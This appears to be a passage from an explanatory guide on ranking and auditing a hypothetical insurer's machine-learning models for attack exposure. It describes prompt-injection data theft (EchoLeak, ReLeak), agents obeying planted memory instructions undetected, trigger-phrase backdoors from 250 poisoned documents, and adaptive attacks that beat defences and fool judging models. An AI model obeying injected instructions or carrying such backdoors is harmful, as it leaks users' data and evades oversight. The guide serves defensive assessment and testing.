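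Black-box evasion and model extraction, which require little access, scored highest. Poisoning scored relatively low because the attacker has to write to the training data. That reasoning doesn't hold for the insurer's email sorter, which learns from messages that anyone can send. An organisation that uses such general scores should first check in its own graph whether the access is as hard to get as the experts assumed.

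### Tools that trace data automatically

Drawing a graph by hand is slow, and the graph goes out of date when someone connects a new source. Researchers have therefore built tools, such as TaintAWI, that extract the paths from source code or logs. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents another, which traces how prompts can lead an agent to use powerful tools, such as those that send messages or run commands. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which looks for flaws in tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which works from logs of what an agent did.

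| Tool | Correct reports | Known misses |
|---|---|---|
| TaintAWI | 496 of 519 (96%) | 13 among 400 sampled cases that only other tools had reported |
| AgentFlow | 73 of 100 sampled | 9 among 100 sampled agents it had not reported |
| SCAN-MCP | 124 of 150 (83%) | At least 44 |
| NeuroTaint | 187 of 203 (92%) | 13 of 200 |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tools look for different things and each team tested its own. TaintAWI's 13 misses also understate the problem, because they come from a sample of 400 of the roughly 5,700 reports that the four other tools in the comparison produced and TaintAWI didn't. If the same rate of about 3% held throughout, TaintAWI would have missed up to about 190 real cases, or fewer if the other tools often reported the same ones. It still did much better than those tools, which found only 66 to 78 of its 496 confirmed cases.

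AgentFlow's false alarms are less of a problem for finding exposed models than the table suggests. In 25 of its 27 wrong reports, the path was real, and the report was counted as wrong because the tool at the end was fairly harmless, such as one that could only read files or do arithmetic. The path was therefore right in 98 of the 100 sampled reports. However, AgentFlow traces paths from prompts, so someone still has to find out which prompts outsiders can write to.

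AgentFlow can also draw part of the graph. On 98 of 100 sampled projects, it recorded 2,295 components and 1,008 connections. An existing tool that produces AI bills of materials listed 3,615 components for the same sample but no connections. AgentFlow's graphs were typically small, with a median of 208 nodes and 206 arrows, and the median analysis took 14 seconds. It covers only Python programs that use one of five agent frameworks.

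Tools that read source code can find only the paths an agent could take, because the path it does take depends on the model's output at run time. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which describes a similar tool, warns that the paths the tool lists may be legitimate, disconnected or guarded. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) found 1,566 possible paths in 11 agents and treated them only as targets for tests on the running software. For an assessor who wants a list of exposed models, including too many paths is usually better than missing some, and stricter filters can discard real flaws. With some of its filters removed, SCAN-MCP made 519 reports instead of 150. Most were wrong, but they included 44 real flaws that the full version had discarded.

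Cai and colleagues tested whether a path is good evidence of influence. They built 400 scenarios in which an agent read untrusted content and could then do something sensitive, and the content influenced the action in half of them. The NeuroTaint method looks first for copied text, then for text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way with the untrusted content replaced by something neutral. It classified 371 scenarios correctly. An existing method that mostly treats a path as proof of influence classified 202 correctly, about as many as random guessing would.

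The researchers designed these scenarios to include many paths without influence, so the older method would probably do better on ordinary systems. Unlike tools for source code, NeuroTaint can detect only what has already happened, so a path that no attacker has used yet may leave nothing in the logs.

None of these tools would trace the insurer's claim forms or call counts, because they examine language-model agents and the software around them. But one of NeuroTaint's techniques, adding a unique code to incoming content and checking whether it turns up later, is simple enough to use by hand on any system that handles text. The insurer could send itself an email containing such a code and search the logs of every model's inputs for it. Finding the code would prove that a path exists, even if nobody had drawn it, but failing to find it would be much weaker evidence that there is no path,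 because a summary or translation along the way may have dropped the code. An exact match of this kind was the main evidence in only 15 of the 200 scenarios where untrusted content influenced the agent.

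## Which exposed models should be dealt with first?

Six of the insurer's seven models are exposed, and the insurer probably can't examine them all at once. It makes sense to start with what a manipulated output could do, because the insurer can find that out from its own systems, whereas it can only guess how many people will attack each model and how often they will succeed.

### What an output decides, reveals and triggers

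The fraud scorer decides whether the insurer pays a claim or asks for more evidence, so a wrong score can cost thousands of pounds, whereas a wrong staffing forecast leaves a few employees with too little to do. False fraud alerts matter too. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) include attacks that overwhelm administrators with false alarms in their list of threats for sorting reports of AI security flaws. If clerks had hundreds of false fraud alerts to check, they might approve a claim that the model had flagged correctly.

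The data a model can read matters most when the model can repeat it in its output. The staff assistant can repeat any sentence from a mailbox. The fraud scorer reads bank details and accident reports but returns only a number, so each score can reveal little.

For agents, the insurer also needs to list every action that other systems would accept from them, which may be many more than the developers intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. For example, if the staff assistant logs in as a claims manager, the payment system may accept a payment order from it, even though nobody meant it to make payments.

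### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a quick way to recognise agents that can leak data. Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker controls
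- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and the external communication sends the data to the attacker. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed all three. External communication is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can send data without an email tool, by loading an image from the web or showing a link that the user might click.

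A single tool can supply the whole combination. GitHub's official server for connecting agents to its site could read private code, propose changes in public, and read public bug reports, which anyone can write. Willison lists 17 products in which people found attacks of this kind between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking external communication, which suggests that it is often the easiest of the three to remove.

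*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) turns the trifecta into a permission rule. In its example company, an agent that can read the database can't also send external email or make web requests. If an agent's task seems to call for both, software removes the permission to communicate. The paper describes an agent with all three properties as "unconditionally exploitable", which is too strong, because some agents in the US government test described earlier attempted the leak in only 4% of relevant runs. Willison says there is a "very good chance" of the agent obeying, which also looks high for those agents, though an attacker can usually try many times.

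### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. A session lasts until the model starts again with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't run on its own, and at a minimum needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta took the name from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium web browser, which tells programmers to pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, quoting *Chromium Docs*).

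The insurer's staff assistant has property A because strangers' emails reach employees' mailboxes, and property B because those mailboxes contain customers' personal data. Property C is less obvious, since the assistant only answers questions. But if its answers can load images or include outside links, it can communicate externally and has all three. The insurer could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Drawback |
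|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only emails that employees wrote | It can't help with customers' emails, and employees may quote or forward strangers' text |
| B | It has no access to mailboxes | It can't do its job |
| C | It shows plain text without images or links, and an employee approves anything it sends | Approval takes time, and employees may approve without reading |

Removing C is the best choice here, but a stranger's email could still distort the assistant's answers. It could make the assistant report that a customer has changed bank accounts, and a clerk who believed this would pay the wrong account, even though the assistant had taken no action. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response.

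An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data (A and C). It then switches to internal systems with its external communication turned off, and can't switch back. This works because any attacker's instructions still in the context can no longer make the agent send anything out.

### Objections to the two rules

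In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", although an agent that combines untrusted input with the ability to change state could still do damage. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

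Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but leaves developers to decide which systems are sensitive. The insurer's email sorter reads strangers' text and moves messages between departments. Few people would call a mail queue sensitive, but someone could use the sorter to delay a legal complaint past its deadline.

Checking agents one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) gives an example of a team that breaks the Rule of Two even though each agent keeps it, because text passes between the agents. Suppose the insurer's assistant can't send anything but saves its summaries in a shared folder, and another agent reads that folder and writes to customers. The assistant has only A and B. The letter-writing agent seems to have only B and C, since it reads only internal summaries. Yet a summary could carry a stranger's instructions to the second agent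 and make it send private data to the attacker. The paper proposes combining each agent's permissions with a graph of where text can flow. The search for exposed models similarly treats a model's output as another source of attacker-controlled input.

The limit to a single session is another weakness, because some agents keep notes between sessions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested whether instructions planted in an agent's memory affect later sessions. Averaged over four configurations, agents adopted the attacker's aim in 56% of eligible cases while completing the user's task and showing no anomaly the evaluators could detect. An agent could therefore read a malicious web page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and act on it on Tuesday, when it does. An assessor should count the agent's memory as an untrusted input if it can contain anything from a session that had property A.

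Neither rule accounts for how often an attack works. An agent that obeys planted instructions 4% of the time breaks the Rule of Two just as much as one that obeys 37% of the time. There is a good argument for ignoring the success rate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contends that defences that depend on the model itself are unlikely to be reliable against powerful attackers, so designers should assume that individual components will fail. But an organisation with a dozen agents that all break the rule needs to compare the likely losses to decide which to fix first.

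The rules are also little help with predictive models. On a literal reading, the fraud scorer has all three properties, because it takes in customers' claims and private records and its score can hold up a payment, but an attacker can't make it send anyone a file. Its risk comes from wrong scores, whose cost is easier to estimate.

### How much accuracy is robustness worth?

Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning a model that outsiders can't reliably push towards a chosen output. Robust models are usually less accurate, because training makes them ignore clues that are useful but easy to fake. The training can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. The researchers ask when this is worth it, using the following quantities:

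- $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy on normal inputs.
- $z$ is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- $c_n$ is the cost of an ordinary error, and $c_a$ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. On the robust model, attacks have no special effect, and it gets them wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. The two models have the same expected cost per input when

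$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the cost of the ordinary model and the right side that of the robust one. Subtracting $c_n(1-p)(1-A)$ from both sides gives

$$c_a p = c_n(1-p)z + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

Moving $c_a p(1-A)$ to the left leaves $c_a pA$ there, and every remaining term on the right contains $z$. The break-even point is therefore

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

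The table gives the break-even loss of accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary model that is 95% accurate. Ignoring training costs, a robust model is worth having if it loses less than this.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attacked errors cost the same | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

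Raff and colleagues consider a case in which 1% of inputs are attacks and a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error. The robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate to break even, and they conclude that most companies shouldn't build one. But they also explain why equal costs are unrealistic. An ordinary borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it or face legal action, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad, so the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the accuracy loss at which the robust model breaks even rises from about 1 percentage point to almost 48.

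A loss of 48 points would leave the robust model 47% accurate. On a task with two equally common answers, a coin toss is 50% accurate and attackers can't influence it, so on these assumptions tossing a coin would be slightly cheaper than using the ordinary model. An organisation that gets such a result should probably stop letting the model make the decision alone, whether or not a robust version is available.

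### Slips in the printed equations

Two of the paper's later equations appear to contain misprints. One is equation 2, a simplified form of the break-even condition, which reads $pc_az + c_n = p(c_aA + c_nz)$. The second term on the left should be $c_nz$. As printed, the equation gives $pA = 1$ when the costs are equal, which is impossible unless every input is an attack and the model is never wrong. With the $z$ restored, it gives $z = pA$ in that case, the result Raff and colleagues go on to use.

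Equation 3 adds $D_R$, the extra cost of training a robust model. It has a minus sign before $c_a p$ on the robust side, which should be a plus to match equation 1. Again, the paper's next result, $c_n = D_R/(Ap-z)$, follows only if the sign is corrected.

A more important problem is that $D_R$ is a one-off cost, while everything else in the equation is a cost per input. The saving has to be multiplied by the number of inputs, $N$, that the model will handle before its replacement. It also helps to drop the assumption that every attack works. If a share $s$ of attacks fools the ordinary model, the robust model pays for itself when

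$$N\left[c_a p(sA - z) - c_n(1-p)z\right] > D_R$$

Suppose the insurer's fraud scorer is 95% accurate and handles 20,000 claims a year, 1% of which are attacks. An ordinary error costs £50 of a clerk's time, a successful attack costs £3,000, and a robust scorer would be 3 percentage points less accurate. If every attack works on the present scorer, the robust one saves about £522,000 a year. If one attack in ten works, it saves about £9,300, which might not cover the cost of training it. The insurer could therefore learn more from testing how often attacks work than from refining its other estimates.

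Raff and colleagues also write that robustness helps most when the standard model is least accurate. Their equation gives the opposite result, since the break-even $z$ rises with $A$. An inaccurate model would get many of the attacked inputs wrong even without an attack, so resisting attacks brings less benefit.

### Which attacks do Raff and colleagues consider realistic?

The researchers then rate how much a typical company should worry about each attack. They put extraction in the same row as inversion, in which an attacker recovers information about the training data from a model's answers.

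| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Extraction and inversion | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

"Realistic" attacks have a reasonable chance of success. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but an organisation can stop them with existing methods, without needing a robust model. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the organisation is negligent, and "impractical" ones need so much information that they wouldn't be worth the attacker's effort.

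Each rating is based on rough values for the terms in the cost model, such as "low", "medium" or "≈0" for the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues inferred these values from the scenario and their own judgement, so the table is an informed opinion, not a measurement. They give poisoning a large cost, and conclude that its risk is about zero only because they put its probability at about zero.

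The ratings apply to an average company, and the paper lists exceptions. White-box evasion becomes practical after a data theft, or when a company ships its model to users who can take the software apart. If the insurer put the damage estimator inside its customer app instead of on its own server, the "impractical" rating would no longer apply. Raff and colleagues also single out governments, suppliers of models to other companies, and banks and other financial institutions as at special risk, so an insurer shouldn't rely much on the average ratings. The table doesn't cover prompt injection.

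### Poisoning with 250 documents

The paper dismisses poisoning partly on the grounds that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. An experiment published in the same month as Meta's rule weakens this argument in the case of language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

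Researchers planted a backdoor that made models output gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but 250 were enough for every model size tested, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

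This is consistent with the theoretical result, mentioned earlier, that an attacker may need around 9% of the training examples to push a model's accuracy below 90%. That result is about overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. To plant a backdoor, an attacker only has to get the model to learn one rare association.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. They taught a model from Meta's Llama family to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

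The experiments don't show that an outsider could do this to a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex ones may need more examples. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and the researchers didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies do before release. The attacker in the fine-tuning experiment wrote both the requests and the answers. If the insurer fine-tuned its chatbot on old conversations, a malicious customer would have written only the customer's half.

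Even so, "unrealistic" seems wrong for models that learn from public web pages or, like Gmail's spam classifier, from whatever people send in. The rating is more convincing for a model trained on records that only employees can create, because an outsider would find it hard to plant even 250 false entries. Organisations that buy a language model can't do much about its original training data, but they can count how many of their own fine-tuning examples one outsider could supply.

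### Model extraction on an industrial scale

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens from American language models since late 2024. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The agencies say that it significantly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs. The companies apparently think copying a model makes commercial sense. Raff and colleagues doubt this, because the copy will be no better than the original and the copier will always be behind.

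American companies had already reported some of this activity. Lawfare notes that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack with 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have had to be very low to stop the copying.

Raff and colleagues were probably right about the quality of the copies. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports a White House memo's claim that the copiers couldn't reproduce the American models' full capabilities but could sell similar models at a lower price. A cheaper, slightly worse model can still be very profitable. The US government has a strategic interest in how people see Chinese AI, but the companies' reports support the main claim that extraction happens on a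 large scale.

The rating of "solvable" also looks generous. The existing method Raff and colleagues have in mind is differential privacy, which protects training data by adding randomness so that the results reveal little about any one record. They say only that it can help slow copying down.

This changes little for most organisations, because few own a model that a competitor would make millions of queries to copy. The insurer's damage estimator isn't such a model, but a fraudster might want a rough copy to practise on. What that copy is worth to the fraudster depends on the value of the fraud, not the price of the model.

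### Cheaper attacks

Raff and colleagues expect their advice to go out of date. They argue that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the models themselves will eventually take less effort than other kinds of attack. AI tools could make this happen sooner by doing work that used to need a specialist.

An October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, summarised by Willison, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them over 90% of the time. In one method, an attacking model queried the defended system and tried again after each answer, over 32 sessions of five rounds each. An attacker could make that many attempts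 on almost any public front end.

The study counted attempts, not money, and covered only language models, so it can't show how fast the price of fooling a fraud scorer is falling. In the cost model, cheaper attacks would increase both the share of inputs that are attacks and the share of attacks that succeed. A rise in attacks from 0.1% to 1% of inputs raises the break-even loss from 8.6 points to 47.7 when attacked errors cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones. An organisation that decided two years ago to leave a model alone should therefore redo the calculation, even if the model hasn't changed.

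### Microsoft's two rating schemes

Microsoft publishes a simple matrix for companies starting to assess their AI systems, and a separate severity guide that its security team uses to handle reports of flaws in Microsoft's own products. The table shows both alongside the black-box ratings by Raff and colleagues.

| Attack | Raff and colleagues | Matrix: likelihood | Matrix: impact | Highest rating in severity guide |
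|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | High | Medium | Critical |
| Extraction | Solvable | High | Low | Critical |
| Inversion | Solvable | Medium | High | Important |
| Membership inference | Solvable | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Low | High | Critical |
| Prompt injection | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Critical |

The matrix also has an exploitability column, but it matches the likelihood column in every row, so it adds no information. Microsoft intends the matrix as a starting point and suggests that each organisation create its own with help from security architects, machine-learning engineers and the people who test its AI systems by attacking them.

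Extraction has a low impact in the matrix but can be critical in the guide, and both ratings can be reasonable. The matrix gives one value for all companies, and most have little to lose from a copied model. Microsoft's guide rates extraction as critical if the model's design or weights are confidential, and low if they are public. It rates poisoning as critical if the model's decisions affect other users, and low if they affect only the attacker. The eight experts surveyed by Bitton and colleagues ranked poisoning fairly low, but they were also scoring attacks in general, not attacks on a particular model.

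The guide is more useful for ranking because it starts from the consequences of an attack. A prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is "important", one level lower, if the user has to click. If the attacker can only influence the text of an answer, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

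The insurer would have to add a line to the guide for attacks that cause a wrong payment, though. The guide also classes evasion that only produces a wrong output as a content issue, but for a fraud scorer the wrong output causes the entire loss. The guide suits a software company that mainly needs to protect its customers' accounts.

Microsoft's advice for other companies includes a second set of severity levels, based on what a model is used for and what data it handles. These are harder to apply because a model that takes in sensitive personal data appears under both "critical" and "high". Most of the insurer's models handle customers' personal data, so nearly all of them would fall into the top two levels, which wouldn't help the insurer decide which to deal with first.

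### Ranking the insurer's models

The following order assumes that the staff assistant's answers can load images from the web, that the chatbot can read only public information about the insurer's products, and that the damage estimate normally sets the payment.

| Order | Model | Worst plausible result | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff assistant | Theft of customers' data from mailboxes | One email that works, out of as many as they like |
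| 2 | Damage estimator | Inflated payments, and misleading data for the fraud scorer | A customer login and a few photos |
| 3 | Fraud scorer | Payment of false claims | A policy, a consistent story and days of waiting |
| 4 | Email sorter | Delayed or misdirected mail | An email |
| 5 | Chatbot | Embarrassing or false answers | A web browser |
| 6 | Staffing forecast | A few unnecessary shifts | Hundreds of phone calls |

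The temperature model isn't on the list because no attacker-controlled input reaches it.

The assistant comes first because it breaks the Rule of Two and a single successful attack could expose thousands of customers. Under Microsoft's guide, the severity of such a flaw would be critical, or important if the employee had to click something. If the insurer limited the assistant to plain text, an attacker could still mislead employees but could no longer steal data automatically, and the assistant would probably drop to third place.

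The damage estimator and the fraud scorer are harder to rank. A false claim can cost more than an inflated one, but the estimator returns a price within seconds for up to 10 photos per claim, so a customer can try different photos and submit the one with the highest price. This is black-box evasion, which Raff and colleagues consider realistic, and it needs no technical skill if changing the angle or lighting is enough to raise the price. Dealing with the estimator first would also improve one of the fraud scorer's two inputs.

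The email sorter ranks above the chatbot because its mistakes affect other customers, and because someone who can manipulate it can choose which employees receive a malicious email.

The insurer's chatbot is a lower priority, even though any stranger can send it thousands of messages a day. It can draw only on public information, so it has nothing to leak, and the person who manipulates it is usually the only one who sees the answer. If the insurer later lets it look up customers' policies, it should move to the top of the list, because an attacker could then read stolen data directly in the reply.

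## How is a model's exposure audited before deployment?

An organisation that has ranked its exposed models knows which of them could do the most harm, but not whether an outsider could really manipulate them. An audit tries to find out. Suppose the insurer wants to move its staff assistant, the model at the top of its ranking, to a newer language model. Before the release, it could go through these steps:

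| Step | Who does it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the version and scope | The assistant's owner and the engineer who will release it | A list of components and settings, with version numbers |
| 2. Check the data-flow map against the running system | The engineers who run it, with the auditor watching | Logs that show which test messages arrived |
| 3. Choose threats for each input path | The auditor and the owner | A list of tests, with a reason for each omission |
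| 4. Set the attacker's knowledge and query budget | The auditor and the security team | A written description of the attacker |
| 5. Attack the whole system | Testers who didn't build it | A log of every attempt, including failures |
| 6. Record the findings | The testers | Instructions for repeating each successful attack |
| 7. Decide on release | The manager who answers for any losses | A signed decision with conditions |

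### Fixing the version and checking the map

Along with the version of the language model, the insurer should record the assistant's instructions, retrieval settings, tools, permissions and filters, because a change to any of them can change the result of an attack. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states that the model behaves differently from earlier ones and covers what to do with instructions written for those models. Tests of the old instructions on the old model are therefore weak evidence of how the new model and its instructions will respond to an attack. If the provider offers a fixed version of the model, the insurer should use it so that the model doesn't change between the test and the release.

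The scope lists the input paths, users and outputs that the testers will examine. If they don't have time to test email attachments, for example, the manager who decides on release needs to know that attachments are untested.

Engineers then check each arrow on the data-flow map by sending in a unique code and searching the assistant's logs for it. They should also try the routes the map shows as closed. In the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, data left through a route the documentation described as blocked. For the same reason, the list of permissions should come from the system that enforces them, not a design document.

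The check works much the same way for predictive models. *How to Use the OWASP AI Testing Guide to Pentest AI Applications*, published by Astra, a company that sells security tests, uses a fraud detection system as an example. The tester maps the interface that supplies transactions, finds the servers that run the model, traces the training data to its sources, and locates the interface that finally approves or denies a transaction. For the insurer's fraud scorer, the last step would show whether a claim with a low score goes through any other check before it is paid.

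### How OWASP turns a system's properties into tests

OWASP, the volunteer-run security project, publishes two guides that help organisations choose tests. One of them, the *AI Exchange*, divides threats into attacks through a model's input, attacks on its development environment and supply chain, and conventional attacks on the running system. It provides a decision tree for choosing between them and a separate threat diagram for ready-made models. An organisation that trains its own fraud scorer has to consider whether its data could be poisoned, whereas one that rents a language model relies on the provider to manage most of that risk. The guide therefore includes a step for verifying the responsibilities of outside parties, which for the insurer would mean asking the provider for evidence.

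OWASP's AI Testing Guide describes the tests themselves. According to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 came out in November 2025. A summary on skills.cat counts 44 tests in four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. OWASP includes tests for membership inference and inversion, but also for goal alignment and for robustness to new data, which aren't mainly about hostile outsiders. An auditor who is short of time has to pick the tests that match the map. For the insurer, the choice might look like this:

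| What the map shows | Threat | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads strangers' text | Indirect prompt injection | Email instructions to an employee, then ask the staff assistant ordinary questions |
| Strangers type to a language model | Direct prompt injection | Try to make the chatbot promise cover that a policy excludes |
| An outsider chooses the input and gains from the output | Evasion | Photograph one dent in many ways and compare the damage estimator's prices |
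| An outsider sees many numerical outputs | Model extraction | Train a copy on the estimator's prices and see how well it predicts new ones |
| Outsiders' data enters retraining | Poisoning | Retrain a spare email sorter with some hostile messages added |
| A model trained on personal records returns scores to outsiders | Membership inference | Try to tell customers in the training data from others |

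The staffing forecast receives only a count of calls, so it doesn't need a test for prompt injection. The auditor should write that reason down so that if someone later adds call transcripts to the input, the next auditor will see that the reason no longer holds.

The skills.cat summary lists a description of the system's architecture as optional but recommended. It is closer to essential for an audit of exposure, because testers who saw only the staff assistant's chat window wouldn't know that strangers' emails reach it through the email sorter.

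### Why cheap tricks belong in the test set

Many research attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients and use them to find an input that fools the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no case of criminals doing this in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports.

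The researchers then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, in the study behind NIST's figure of 100 adversarial images. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners and the third-placed team both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. The number of queries was therefore a poor measure of effort, and an auditor should also record the testers' hours. Researchers rarely record theirs. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine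 learning that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and those three counted only expenses.

This evidence can't show that no criminal uses gradients, because victims may not notice or report a sophisticated attack. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders normally have neither the weights nor a way to query the model. It argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

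Attackers can still search systematically when the weights are secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever works best. Testers should probably begin with simple tricks, since these are the attacks the insurer is most likely to face, and automate a search if the tricks fail. For the damage estimator, they would try different angles and lighting, cropped pictures and photos of another car before writing a search program.

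### What the testers should know

The auditor sets the attacker's query budget from the limits the organisation has recorded for each path. A customer can send the damage estimator 10 photos per claim, so testers could stage 40 claims with 10 photos each and keep the highest price from each claim. The staff assistant has no such limit, and strangers can send it thousands of emails a day. There, the auditor has to base the budget on the time and money an attacker might spend, including any practice on their own copy of the product.

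*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recommends telling human testers about every defence in the system. A stranger wouldn't have this information but may have months to attack, while testers probably have a week or two, so the extra knowledge partly makes up for their lack of time. It can also make attacks more successful. One defence the researchers studied runs a model twice and compares its actions to detect planted instructions. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this defence and 95% with it.

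The auditor can run both versions and report the results separately. If only the informed testers succeed, the insurer knows that its safety depends partly on a secret, and can consider how long the secret will last.

### Testing the whole system

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook detected spam with several layers of checks, each combining machine learning with other methods. The early layers blocked attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries. Few messages reached the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict drew on several layers and wasn't immediate. Testing one of those deep-learning models alone would have made an attack look much easier than it was.

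Testing a model alone can also make a system look safer than it is. In EchoLeak, the data left outside the model, when the employee's browser or mail program loaded an image. The insurer's testers should therefore work on a full copy of the system, with the real filters and display software but invented customers and a payment system that moves no money.

Auditors also need to define a successful attack by its effect. For example, they could put an invented customer's bank details in a mailbox and count an attack as successful if the details reach a server they have set up outside the company. Reading the assistant's answers isn't enough, because it can carry out an attacker's instructions and still give a normal-looking answer. Logs of its tool use and network requests are better evidence.

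It also helps to repeat the tests with each safeguard turned off. If attacks succeed 80% of the time without a filter and never with it, the result depends on that filter, and the insurer should test again whenever the filter changes.

Large tests usually need software to judge the results, often another model. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool the judging model too, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand. An auditor should also check a sample of the apparent failures, because successful attacks wrongly marked as failures make the system look safer than it is.

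For each successful attack, the testers record the exact input, the version of the system, what they knew about it, how many attempts and hours the attack took, and what happened. Language models can answer the same input differently each time, so the testers should also repeat the attack, perhaps 10 times, and record how often it works.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts on the staff assistant and all of them fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, a clean result has probability $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

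$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

For other numbers of attempts, $3/n$ is a good approximation. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success:

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

So the clean test doesn't rule out an attacker who would probably succeed within a hundred emails. To limit that attacker's total chance to 5%, the insurer would have to show that $p$ is below about 0.05%, which takes about 5,800 clean attempts. In general, it needs

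$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58$$

clean test attempts for every attempt the attacker might make. This is feasible for a path that accepts a few claims a year. For a mailbox that accepts thousands of emails a day, testing alone can't provide that assurance.

The automated judge adds to the uncertainty. If it misses one in five successful attacks, 300 attempts with no recorded success are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.25%, rather than 1%.

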